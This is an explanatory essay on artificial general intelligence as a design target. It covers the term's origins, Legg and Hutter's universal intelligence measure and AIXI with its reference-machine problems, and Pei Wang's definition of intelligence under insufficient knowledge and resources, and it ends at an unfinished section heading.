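# Artificial general intelligence as a design target: criteria for generality and the research programmes built on them

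## Narrow and general systems, and how the goal got its name

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the name that some researchers gave in the early 2000s to an old aim of artificial intelligence, which is to build a machine that can handle or learn many kinds of task without its makers having to redesign it for each one. Such a machine is called a general system, while a narrow system performs well only on the tasks its designers had in mind and must be redesigned for others. Nobody has settled how many kinds of task a general system must cover, or how well it must do on them. Researchers have proposed various criteria that a system must meet to count as generally intelligent. Many of them also tried to build what they had defined, so researchers who disagreed about the definition also disagreed about what sort of machine to make.

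### Reprogramming and teaching

The usual example of a narrow system is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) adds a less obvious example, Watson. This IBM question-answering system beat two all-time champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy* in early 2011. Watson was narrow even though quiz questions can cover any subject. It got a question about Chicago's airports wrong that any frequent flier in the country could have answered, and adapting its technology to insurance or a call centre would have required significant reprogramming and people to score the relevant data by hand. Adams and colleagues compare this to performing brain surgery on a person each time they meet a new kind of task.

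The comparison shows that the kind of outside help matters, not the amount. A surgeon needs many years of help from other people before operating alone. With lessons, examples and practice, learners change themselves, while reprogramming means that somebody else changes them. Adams and colleagues' first requirement for AGI is accordingly that new tasks should not require reprogramming the agent. They had adapted an earlier list that demanded a fixed structure for all tasks, and they deliberately loosened it to let a system change its own structure, even drastically, as long as the programmer does not intervene.

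*Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) distinguishes narrow from general systems by whose intelligence solves the problem. In a narrow project, the programmer or data scientist works out the solution and the program carries it out. This distinction has some merit but is less clear than it sounds, because whoever writes a good learning algorithm also supplies ingenuity from outside, though it goes into the system's ability to take up tasks rather than into one task.

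Three terms help make such comparisons precise. The agent is the system that acts, the environment is whatever it perceives and acts on, and the task is what it is supposed to achieve there. For Deep Blue, the agent is the machine with its program, the environment is the board with an opponent, and the task is to win. Adams and colleagues want anyone who tests an AGI system to specify all three, because otherwise a lab can give a convincing demonstration that other labs cannot repeat or compare with their own work. Generality is also hard to compare because people count tasks differently. "Answering quiz questions" can count as one task or several thousand, so Watson can be classed as narrow or fairly broad.

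### Breadth and level

The range of tasks a system can handle is separate from how well it handles them. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, describes the first large language models, programs trained to predict the next word of a text, as barely articulate but general. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who did more than anyone to spread the term AGI, also distinguishes the generality of an intelligence from its degree. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), treats "highly capable" and "highly general" as separate requirements.

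People who agree on the two dimensions can still disagree about where a given system falls on them. In *AGI Progress Report*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng compared early language models to a calculator. He wrote that they had some superhuman abilities, as a calculator has in arithmetic, but still could not learn many things that people could. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, thinks AGI arrived with those same models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things they had not been directly trained to do. Ng was considering what a system can learn, while Agüera y Arcas was considering what it can already be asked to do. Much of the later disagreement over criteria is about this same difference.

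People have recently come to conflate the two dimensions. Agüera y Arcas remarks that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, a system far above the human level. This shift in meaning makes it hard to assess announcements such as OpenAI's in September 2026 that AGI may have arrived or be imminent.

At the other extreme, critics have sometimes taken "general" to mean able to solve every problem. Wang replies in *Artificial General Intelligence: A Gentle Introduction* (2007, an online history still being updated) that no AGI project has proposed this goal. In 2007, Wang and Goertzel described the goal as a system with the potential to solve any problem in any domain, "given proper experience". This is still a very strong claim, but it concerns what a system could learn to do, so a system can satisfy it while being bad at most things today.

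### From the Dartmouth proposal to "AGI"

The founders of AI did not need the word "general", because general intelligence was the only kind they had in mind. McCarthy (1955) wrote *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon. They started from the conjecture that people could describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The four wanted machines that would use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. The proposal claimed only that a chosen group working for a summer might make a significant advance on one or more of these problems, though *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* claims McCarthy expected machines with all these abilities within a few months.

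Large attempts followed, including Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's General Problem Solver and, in the 1980s, Japan's Fifth Generation Computer project. They missed their original goals, and during the 1970s and 1980s most of the field turned to special-purpose work. Nilsson (1995), in *Eye on the Prize*, called the resulting systems "performance programs", highly competent in a small area of expertise. Nilsson also expected the field to return soon to general programs, which would use the specialised ones as tools, much as people do. That prediction has held up well. Musser notes that today's language models use other computational modules to cover their weak spots.

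Wang and Goertzel (2012), in *Introduction: What Is the Matter Here?*, report opinions on both sides of whether AI's turn to narrow work was a mistake. The favourable view, which they quote from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, is that AI became a more rigorous science. Researchers built on existing theories, based their claims on theorems or hard experimental evidence, and showed that the work mattered outside toy examples. Wang and Goertzel grant the practical achievements but hold that results in narrow domains brought no clear progress towards general-purpose systems, and that the field had become so fragmented that it might be impossible to put the parts together. Their complaint was badly timed, because Wang's own history dates the rise of deep learning from 2012, and deep learning, which produced the language models, grew out of machine learning and not out of the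 AGI projects.

The first known use of the phrase comes from outside AI research altogether. Mark Gubrud, a physicist then at the University of Maryland, wrote about arms races in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). By advanced artificial general intelligence Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can stand in for a human intelligence in almost any phase of industrial or military operations. They need not be conscious, and they need not resemble a brain. What worried Gubrud was replacement. People limit the scale of production and of war, because they tire, make mistakes and resist orders, and a machine that could run a mine, fly an aircraft and plan a battle would remove the limit. (When Burnell and colleagues quote this definition in 2026, the words "industrial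 or military" are missing.)

Nobody in AI seems to have noticed. Some five years later, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful AI. Goertzel (2011) recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that the working title was "Real AI", which was bound to cause offence, so he emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but liked the alternatives less. "Strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using, implied that all other systems were weak, which was an odd description of Deep Blue. John Searle had also already used the term in philosophy for a thesis about whether machines that behave intelligently really have minds. Another advantage of the new phrase was that it recalled the "g factor", the general ability that psychologists infer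 from IQ tests.

Accounts of the term's coinage differ slightly. Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date it to 2001; Goertzel says "2002 or so", and TIME also gives 2002. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, co-written by the AI researcher Peter Voss, credits Goertzel, Legg and Voss jointly. Goertzel's account is probably the most reliable on the main point, since he gives away credit he could easily have kept. Someone pointed out Gubrud's paper to Goertzel only years later.

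Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* appeared at the end of November 2006 with a 2007 copyright date, although most of it was written in 2002 and 2003. Its definition has little in common with Gubrud's. The editors wanted systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems "that they didn't know about at the time of their creation". This definition adds learning and no longer uses the human brain as the yardstick. The term "artificial general intelligence" therefore had two meanings almost from the start, one about replacing people and the other about handling unforeseen problems, and its users have shifted between them ever since.

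### A field apart

In the book, Goertzel and Pennachin wrote that they were naming a body of work that had so far lacked a name, and that it differed from run-of-the-mill AI in its explicit aim of engineering general intelligence in the short term. Legg recalled on *DeepMind: The Podcast* (2022) that ten or twelve years earlier the idea had been "lunatic fringe", and that other researchers would roll their eyes and walk away. Some of them later applied for jobs at DeepMind. Goertzel told Musser that anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase".

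These recollections come from people who feel vindicated, which may have coloured them. But Ng, who was well inside the mainstream, remembers something similar. In the letter *Artificial General Intelligence: Hope or Hype?*, Ng describes co-organising a workshop on human-level AI at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, when the topic was controversial and only a very small group of deep-learning researchers cared about it. So the mainstream did not shut the topic out completely. According to Wang's history, calls for general-purpose research returned between about 2004 and 2007, from both inside and outside the mainstream.

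The outsiders organised anyway, and about 40 researchers came to a workshop in 2006. The first AGI conference met at the University of Memphis on 1–3 March 2008. Its proceedings, *Artificial general intelligence, 2008* (Wang, Goertzel and Franklin, 2008), described their subject as the attempt to study and reproduce intelligence as a whole, independently of any domain. A journal followed in 2009, and the group also set up a society.

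Rejection was one reason for this, and a disagreement about method was another. According to Wang and Goertzel, most AGI researchers believed that a general system can't be built by combining special-purpose systems and has to be designed as a whole from the start. If that is right, ordinary AI research is a poor place to do the work, because a half-finished design for a whole mind won't beat a program tuned for a particular contest and won't produce a theorem. The group needed somewhere to present designs that would look unimpressive for years, though a group with a bad idea would have the same need.

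Critics of AGI did not make a very consistent case. After the 2006 workshop, Wang and Goertzel set out to answer objections including that AGI is impossible, that existing AI research already includes it, that it is too early to start, and that it is dangerous. In 2012 they still found no consensus among AGI researchers on the field's exact objective, only a shared attitude that AI is a single problem and that people can work on it directly now.

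### What a design target does

A test of general intelligence needs at least a running system. Burnell and colleagues propose such a test, in which they divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and attention, and compare systems with people on each. They say explicitly that they are concerned with what a system accomplishes, not how, so their scheme does not prescribe how to build one. This is an advantage in a test, because it can compare machines built in completely different ways.

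Before building anything, a team must decide what the system will remember, whether it will keep learning in use, what it should do when time runs out, and which of these matters enough to give up something else for. A design target is a conception of general intelligence definite enough to guide these choices. Wang and Goertzel say that a good theory lets an engineer set objectives, justify assumptions and lay out milestones, and that an AGI project often starts from a blueprint of the whole system, called an architecture. They warn that an error in the theory will eventually show up in the project, and that technical repairs can rarely correct it. A team can therefore lose twenty years to a bad target, which is a greater harm than misjudging a machine with a bad test.

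Wang's survey of what researchers mean by "general" shows that the meaning they choose affects how they build and test a system. If a general system is one that can solve whatever humans can solve, it makes sense for it to learn from what humans have written and to be tested on human problems. Wang connects this reading with language models. If the system must solve every computable problem, researchers are led to AIXI, the mathematician Marcus Hutter's definition of an ideal agent, and must look for approximations because no computer can run it in full. Wang's own system, NARS, has a more modest requirement, that it can at least *try* any problem it can represent. Its designer must consider from the start how it will spend its time, because it will never have enough. Wang concludes that the best way to reach one of these goals is usually a poor way to reach another.

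Targets also have to help researchers judge partial progress, which is harder than describing the end goal. Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence: Concept, State of the Art, and Future Prospects*, thought it relatively easy to say what would show full human-level AGI (a robot that graduates from university, for instance) but found measures of partial progress controversial and problematic. A robot that has failed to graduate may be close to human-level AGI or may rest on entirely the wrong approach. Adams and colleagues tried to address this by ordering their milestones along human development from birth to adulthood. This helps if machines develop roughly as children do, which is a large assumption.

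### Four hard cases

Most criteria agree that an educated adult has general intelligence and that a rock does not. They disagree on stranger cases, four of which are useful for comparing the criteria.

Deep Blue is the easiest case because it played chess at the highest level and could do nothing else. A criterion that counts it as generally intelligent treats a high level of performance as if it were breadth. The reason a criterion excludes Deep Blue still matters. It might do so because the machine could do only one thing, because it could not learn a second, or because its programmers had done the thinking.

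The next case is an imaginary exhaustive searcher with unlimited time, which can be given any problem whose answers it can check. It lists all possible computer programs from the shortest upwards and runs them in turns, a few steps each, so that a program that never halts cannot hold up the others. It stops when one of them produces an answer that passes the check. If any program can solve the problem, the searcher will eventually succeed, without insight or learning. But the search can take an enormous amount of time. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, so each additional bit doubles the number of candidates. At 300 bits, less than forty characters of ordinary text, there are about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If we judge generality by results alone, we have to rank this searcher very high, but we need not if we also count time or experience. Researchers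 have made similar assumptions about resources. Goertzel recalls in his preface to *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* that some of the best mathematics in the earlier book assumed nearly infinite computing resources.

A newborn child is the opposite of the searcher. It can do almost nothing, but with some years of ordinary experience it will learn to talk, cook, argue and perhaps do algebra. In the Kurzweil Library's *Essentials of general intelligence*, the text of a chapter for the 2007 book, Voss holds that the mark of general intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and skills, not having a lot of them. On that view, the newborn already qualifies. Burnell and colleagues compare systems with adults who have finished secondary school, and a newborn would come last on nearly every test they could set. That result would fit their aim, which is to measure present abilities.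 Somebody who wants to build a machine, though, has to decide whether to aim for the infant's ability to learn or the graduate's existing skills.

The last case is a language model whose developers freeze its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, after training. A frozen model can still learn a good deal from the text in front of it. Given instructions and a few worked examples, it may carry out a task that appeared nowhere in its training. It loses what it learned when that text is gone, unless the harness, the software that feeds the model information and carries out its actions, has saved some notes. Whether this counts as learning to solve new problems, as the 2007 definition requires, depends on whether learning has to last and on whether the notes are part of the system or an outside input. Burnell and colleagues would evaluate the model and its built-in tools together.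 They admit the awkward consequence that the same model then becomes more or less intelligent depending on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent when given a calculator.

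## Achieving goals in every computable environment

Some researchers have tried to define general intelligence without using people as the standard. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wrote an equation meant to place a fly, a chess computer, a person and machines that nobody has built yet on a single scale.

### From ten definitions to one

Legg and Hutter started with ten definitions of intelligence from psychologists that seemed to them to take a similar view. Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test, wrote of adapting oneself to circumstances. W. F. Dearborn wrote of the capacity to profit by experience, W. V. Bingham of solving new problems, and Robert Sternberg of skill in achieving whatever you want to attain in life. In all of these, an individual deals with something outside itself and can succeed or fail, which implies a goal. The stress on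 learning also implies that the individual doesn't know in advance what it will face. Legg and Hutter condensed this into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

Legg and Hutter chose the ten definitions for their similarity, so the agreement among them is weak evidence of what psychologists in general think. Other definitions look quite different. One, which 52 experts signed, lists abilities such as reasoning, planning and abstract thought. Legg and Hutter reply that such abilities matter because they help an agent reach its goals, and that a machine might reach the same goals with abilities people lack.

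Hutter had already worked out the ideal agent AIXI and a way of ranking other agents below it, and Legg and Hutter derived their equation from that ranking. The psychologists' definitions are therefore better read as a check on the equation than as its origin.

### The measure, term by term

The agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In Legg and Hutter's example, somebody tosses two coins and the player guesses the number of heads. The guess is the action, the coins on the table are the observation, and the reward is a dollar for a correct guess and nothing otherwise. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. With biased coins, a good player would eventually notice the bias and switch guesses.

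The agent learns what its goal is from rewards. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, a shorter first version of their work, Legg and Hutter (2006) point out that one can't assume an agent understands language, and that even a dog can't be taught a task by explaining it. A trainer rewards the dog with treats instead. The dog's goal is always to get treats, but it may have to learn almost anything to get them.

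Legg and Hutter next need a way to total the rewards. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per turn from then on. After 100 turns the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 it trails by 900 to 936. The usual solution is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate. Whatever the rate, though, rewards beyond some point count for almost nothing, and some tasks require looking further ahead than that. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. Some of these environments can then give their rewards early and others late. The value V of an agent in an environment is the total reward it earns there, averaged over all chance outcomes.

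The "wide range" is every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate. This includes random ones, since a program can compute the odds of a coin toss even though it can't predict the toss. There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, using Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given thing on a fixed general-purpose computer called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a long random string generally has no program much shorter than itself. An environment of complexity K gets the weight 2^(−K), so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight.

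The universal intelligence of an agent π, written Υ(π), is the weighted sum over all environments μ:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same numbers and gives 58 as the next term. Simple environments carry more weight, so an agent that favours simple explanations will score better on average.

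Complexity here is separate from difficulty. For example, a very complex environment can be very easy if it gives full reward whatever the agent does.

### A toy calculation

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. A specialist earns 1 in the first and nothing in the others, while a generalist earns 0.6 in each.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist adds | Generalist adds |
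|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| B | 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.01875 |
| C | 10 bits | 0.00098 | 0 | 0.00059 |
| Total | | | 0.125 | about 0.094 |

The specialist scores higher, which is awkward for a measure of generality. A different reference machine might swap the complexities of A and C. The specialist's score would then fall to about 0.001 while the generalist's stayed at 0.094, reversing their order even though neither agent had changed.

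The measure gives more sensible rankings over the full set of environments. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a very basic learner, which keeps a table of what reward followed each action and usually repeats what worked. Deep Blue earns high reward at chess, but chess has little weight because it takes many bits to describe, and Deep Blue fails to exploit even trivial patterns elsewhere. The basic learner therefore ranks higher. A version that remembers two steps back ranks higher still, and one that also plans two steps ahead beats both. Deep Blue ranks low partly because it lacks breadth and partly because chess is complicated. A specialist in something very simple can do well, as the toy case shows.

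Legg and Hutter are unsure how people would rank on their measure of intelligence. Much of the human brain is set up to process signals from human senses, so they suspect that people may not do much better than some learning programs in arbitrary complex environments.

### AIXI and why nobody can run it

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible Υ. At each turn it considers every program that could be generating its environment and rules out those that contradict what it has seen so far. It gives shorter programs more weight among those that remain. It then works through every possible course of future actions and responses up to some horizon, assumes that it will also choose well at each later step, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

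No computer can do this. Finding the shortest program that fits the data requires knowing which candidates will eventually stop and give an answer, and no general procedure can determine that. Planning would be impractical even without this obstacle. With four actions and sixteen possible observations, there are 64 combinations per turn, so looking eight turns ahead means considering about 280 trillion sequences, before counting different rewards. Hutter also described a version with limits on program length and running time, but it still tries every program within those limits and isn't practical either.

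Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, built the first feasible approximation of AIXI by replacing both its learning and its planning with practical substitutes. To learn, their agent considers only models that predict the next bit of experience from a limited number of recent bits (32 to 96 in their experiments), and it favours smaller models. To plan, it samples possible futures at random and concentrates on the promising ones.

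"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" tested its agent on eight small problems without telling it the rules. In one, the agent had to find cheese in a maze while seeing only the walls around its current square. In another, a tiger waited behind one of two doors, and the agent could accept a small penalty to listen for it, which gave the right answer 85% of the time. The agent also played noughts and crosses against a random opponent and a three-card version of poker. Given enough experience and search, it came close to the best possible play on all eight problems and matched or beat two rival learning programs. Reaching that level took five million turns in poker and more than ten seconds of computation per move in the tiger problem.

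Their hardest test was a version of the arcade game Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ possible states, in which the agent saw only nearby walls and hints of food and ghosts. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, which makes them harmless.

This showed that the theory could lead to a working program, which had been in doubt. The program was still some way from general, though. Veness and colleagues set its memory length, planning horizon and exploration rate separately for each problem, and they thought it unrealistic to expect it to handle real images or sound. Later work widened the family of models, and *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) also made it easier for designers to supply background knowledge. This helps in practice but moves away from an agent that starts with only a preference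 for short programs.

### Turning the measure into a test

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) shows that theorists are still working on AIXI. The measure itself had to be approximated, because nobody can compute K or test an agent in infinitely many environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) gets around the first problem by sampling programs at random. If a coin toss decides each bit, a particular program of *n* bits comes up with probability 2^(−n), so sampling produces roughly the right weights without calculating complexity.

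They used a tiny programming language with eight symbols, added an instruction for randomness, and ran each sampled program as an environment. They discarded programs that took too long. Each program ran once with its normal rewards and once with their signs reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero. Most agents were tested on 10,000 samples. In episodes of 100,000 turns, the agents ranked as they had expected. A program that only tracked the average reward of each action ranked lowest, followed by several standard learning algorithms, with the Monte Carlo version of AIXI at the top. AIXI lost its lead in shorter episodes because it learned slowly.

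A ranking that matches expectations is encouraging, but the expectations came from the test's designers. Legg and Veness also mention a related test by other researchers, in which people did no better than a simple table-based learning algorithm. They suspect that its environments, which had simple random patterns, suited algorithms better than people. They may well be right, but this is a problem for the measure too, because random short programs don't much resemble the world people live in. When Legg and Veness looked at their own environments, they couldn't understand many of those with programs of about 30 symbols.

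In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) wanted a test that would work for an ape, a person or a machine, at any level of ability and any speed. An examiner could stop this "anytime test" at any moment and get a score, which would be more accurate the longer the test had run.

Hernández-Orallo had earlier devised a test in which people continue a series of letters, such as a, d, g, j, where the next letter is m. People's scores on it correlated well with their IQ scores. Other work then showed that a specialised program could do reasonably well on some typical IQ tests, which cast doubt on any test of that type. The anytime test therefore uses interaction and rewards. In one illustration, a chimpanzee gets a banana for pressing the button that matches the position of a ball.

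To get a reliable score from few environments, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe require environments that distinguish better agents from worse ones, react immediately, and are balanced in their expected scores. They replace K with a computable quantity, the length of a program plus the logarithm of its running time. The test also chooses environments suited to the agent's level. Complex environments count for more than in Legg and Hutter's definition, where a few very simple ones can dominate the total.

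### The choice of reference machine

The reversal in the toy calculation is the most serious problem with universal intelligence. Mathematicians usually don't worry about the choice of reference machine, because any general-purpose computer can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so changing machines changes K by at most a constant. A difference of seven bits doesn't matter when you are measuring the complexity of a long file, but in Υ it changes an environment's weight by a factor of 128.

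Legg and Hutter knew that the ranking of agents could change with the machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how badly the choice of machine can distort the ranking, which helped undermine the theory Hutter had founded.

The choice of reference machine can make AIXI follow any computable policy, such as doing nothing, unless it expects almost no reward from that policy. For example, an environment could behave normally while the agent does nothing, but give zero reward forever once the agent does anything else. If this environment has a very short program on the reference machine, AIXI starts out giving it a large weight, and does nothing because any other action would risk the punishment. Since the environment looks normal to an agent that does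 nothing, AIXI never gets evidence that the punishment is imaginary. In a prediction task, a reference machine of this kind can make AIXI follow a policy that gets one bit in three right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

It follows that an AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum on another machine's scale, and that any computable policy, including doing nothing, comes close to the maximum on some scale. Leike and Hutter found that an older guarantee was empty as well. Hutter had proved that no agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one, but this is equally true of any other agent, because for each one there is an environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes everything else.

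It is hard to say what makes a machine natural, so it is hard to dismiss the problem on the grounds that nobody would choose such a perverse machine. One proposal is to require short translation programs between the chosen machine and a standard one, but then someone has to choose the standard. The requirement might not exclude the perverse machines either. By Leike and Hutter's figures, making AIXI stick to a policy until it expects less than a hundredth of the maximum reward takes seven bits of translation in one direction. The length in the other direction depends partly on how long the policy's description is, and a policy such as "do nothing" has a short description.

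Legg and Veness give two reasons to worry less about the choice of machine in practice. They used the first simple machine they tried, and small changes to it made no qualitative difference. They also argue that a very powerful agent would score well on any machine if it could first practise on samples. That is plausible, though the agent would in effect be learning from the samples which machine the examiner has chosen.

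AIXI is easier to repair than the measure. The punished agent fails because it never explores. One remedy, given in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, is to have the agent occasionally pick a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and act for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter warn that agents with strong guarantees of this kind have to take actions that, by their own estimates, are probably very harmful or dangerous. Repairing the agent also doesn't settle how to score it. On present evidence, universal intelligence is a family of measures, one for each reference machine, and the choice among them has to be made on grounds outside the theory.

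### Simplicity and reward

Other critics reject the weighting by simplicity altogether. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) say they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They also find "simplicity" too vague to guide decisions, and note that the arguments for it in machine learning concern how much computation is needed and how well predictions carry over to new data, not which environments are likely to be real.

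The charge of vagueness is wrong, because K is exact once someone has chosen the reference machine. The first charge is harder to answer. Legg and Hutter say that using Occam's razor is generally considered rational and that IQ tests reward it, but this describes what people admire and doesn't show that the world is simple. A better argument available to them is that only finitely many environments fall below any given complexity, so weights with a finite sum must eventually shrink towards zero as complexity grows. (Legg and Hutter also use unequal weights to answer the no-free-lunch theorem.) But the argument doesn't require the weight to halve with every bit, and it doesn't settle how to rank the simple environments against each other, which contribute most of the score.

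Reward raises a separate difficulty, because an agent that doesn't care about the reward signal will score badly however capable it is, just as a chimpanzee that dislikes bananas would fail the button test. Legg and Hutter accept that rewards mix up learning what the task is with being able to do it. They also concede that rewards don't occur naturally in a universe, and that a more accurate picture would have a separate goal system that observes the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly. They include this system in the environment for convenience. They won't put it under the agent's control, because a perfect agent would then give itself the maximum reward. This is reasonable for a definition, but it means that Υ measures how well an agent serves goals that somebody else has set, and not its ability to choose goals, which people might also want from a general system.

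### What a designer gets from it

Veness and colleagues compare AIXI to the minimax principle in decision theory, which defines the best choice given unlimited computation but doesn't provide a practical method for finding it. As a design target, AIXI implies that an agent should consider many hypotheses, prefer the shorter ones, and gather information when its value outweighs the effort of getting it. These are good ideas, and the Monte Carlo program used all of them.

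However, that program's designers had little help from the equation in deciding which models to consider, how far to plan and when to explore, and these decisions determined what the program could do. Υ also does not favour one kind of machine over another. Legg and Hutter would call an absurdly large table of prepared answers intelligent if it did well in enough environments, and they say they do not care how it works inside. This may appeal to someone comparing finished systems, but it gives little guidance on what to build next.

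### The newborn and the searcher

Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. They answer that intelligence lies in learning as fast as the problem allows, since doing a task at once depends on experience and managing it eventually may take little intelligence. Their measure partly reflects this, because the score covers the whole run. A newborn misses early rewards but earns more as it learns. An adult has a head start in environments that resemble ordinary life, but those are complex and so have tiny weights. Much of the total comes from small abstract puzzles in which knowing how to cook or argue is no use. The gap between child and adult may therefore be smaller than a school examination would suggest.

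Υ counts turns, not seconds or computing steps. The exhaustive searcher, which runs every possible program until one passes a check, can therefore spend a trillion years between actions and still score as well as a mathematician who sees the answer at once, provided it can check candidate answers privately. If it has to test them on the environment, each failure uses up a turn, and most of the reward may be gone before it succeeds. It would then score lower than an agent that spotted the pattern after three attempts. Legg and Hutter intended the measure to ignore the amount of computation used, since they regard limits on computing resources as no part of the definition of intelligence, a view that Pei Wang disputes. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe include a version of their test that takes time into account, and the searcher would usually still be working when that test ended.

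## Adapting with too little knowledge and time

Pei Wang of Temple University would not call the exhaustive searcher intelligent, however well it scores on universal intelligence. He thinks intelligence is what a system needs when it doesn't know how to solve a problem properly and wouldn't have the resources to carry out the full procedure if it did.

### Finite, in real time, and open

Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* defines intelligence as a system's capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". In textbook computation, by contrast, someone states a problem as a mapping from inputs to outputs, finds an algorithm, and runs it. This approach fails when nobody can state the problem that exactly, nobody has an algorithm, or the algorithm needs more time or memory than the machine has. People constantly handle such problems, though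 imperfectly, and Wang thinks the word "intelligence" refers to this ability.

The condition of insufficient knowledge and resources places three requirements on a system. It must be finite, by which Wang means that it has to manage its limited speed and memory, not merely use them up. It must work in real time, because new tasks can arrive while it is busy with old ones and an answer loses value the longer it takes. Finally, it must be open to any input or task it can represent, even one that contradicts its beliefs or exceeds its current skills.

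Herbert Simon had already described people as having "bounded rationality", meaning that they choose sensibly within their limits. Wang's condition also requires openness, which rules out systems that cope with limited means by accepting only the tasks they can handle, as a pocket calculator does.

"Adapt" also has a narrow meaning. A system must change within its own lifetime and in response to its own experience, so evolution doesn't count. The word refers to the attempt, whether or not it succeeds. A driver who has learned the quickest way to work and takes it on the morning a burst pipe closes the road has still adapted, because past experience justified the choice. Nothing guarantees that the future will resemble the past, so Wang does not require solutions to be certainly correct or optimal, only the best that present knowledge and time allow.

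Wang considers intelligence the opposite of a fixed ability, which we call instinct in animals and computation in machines. Wang admits that a fixed ability is often better, since it is simpler and more efficient in a stable environment. Neither helps in a chaotic environment, so intelligence is worth having when the environment changes, but not too fast.

Deep Blue fails this criterion because it could do nothing but play chess. It did work with too little time, since no computer can search chess to the end. The exhaustive searcher fails because it has unlimited time. A newborn passes easily. A language model with frozen weights is harder to classify because its adaptation doesn't last.

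### Superfluous or wrong?

Legg and Hutter considered Wang's definition and others that mention limited resources, and called this requirement "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that a definition needn't mention limits that are an unavoidable part of reality. But if the limits are avoidable, because somebody discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that people don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources behind it. A rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

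Wang's condition describes the situation a system must be able to work in, and both the rat and the human are in that situation. The rat is a good reply to defining intelligence as performance divided by the resources used, but Wang doesn't define it that way.

The charge that Wang's condition is superfluous also seems mistaken, because the condition excludes nearly all ordinary software. Every physical machine is finite, but most programs never have to deal with that limit because their designers chose tasks that fit the machine. *A General Theory of Intelligence* acknowledges that this requirement is probably the most unusual part of the definition.

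The objection that Wang's definition is wrong is harder to answer. The definition implies that a machine with enough knowledge and computing power for every problem would have no intelligence. Wang points out that all the intelligence tests he knows of have a time limit, stated or not, and that people don't regard trying every possibility as an intelligent way to solve a problem. That is true when a person does it slowly, but it is less clear what people would say about a machine that tried every possibility in a second and then cured a disease.

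Wang also objects that AIXI, Legg and Hutter's ideal agent, can change its rewards through its actions but never its environment. This looks like a misreading. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent at the foot of a playground slide can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then earn a much larger one on the way down. Climbing changes where the agent is, and therefore what it can earn next, while only the rules of the playground stay fixed.

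Legg and Hutter call efficiency a key goal of AI research but want to keep it out of the definition of intelligence. That is reasonable for a scale that measures finished machines. Wang's definition is the more useful design target because it addresses what to ignore and when to stop, choices that the theory of AIXI left to the builders of the Monte Carlo version.

### How NARS weighs evidence

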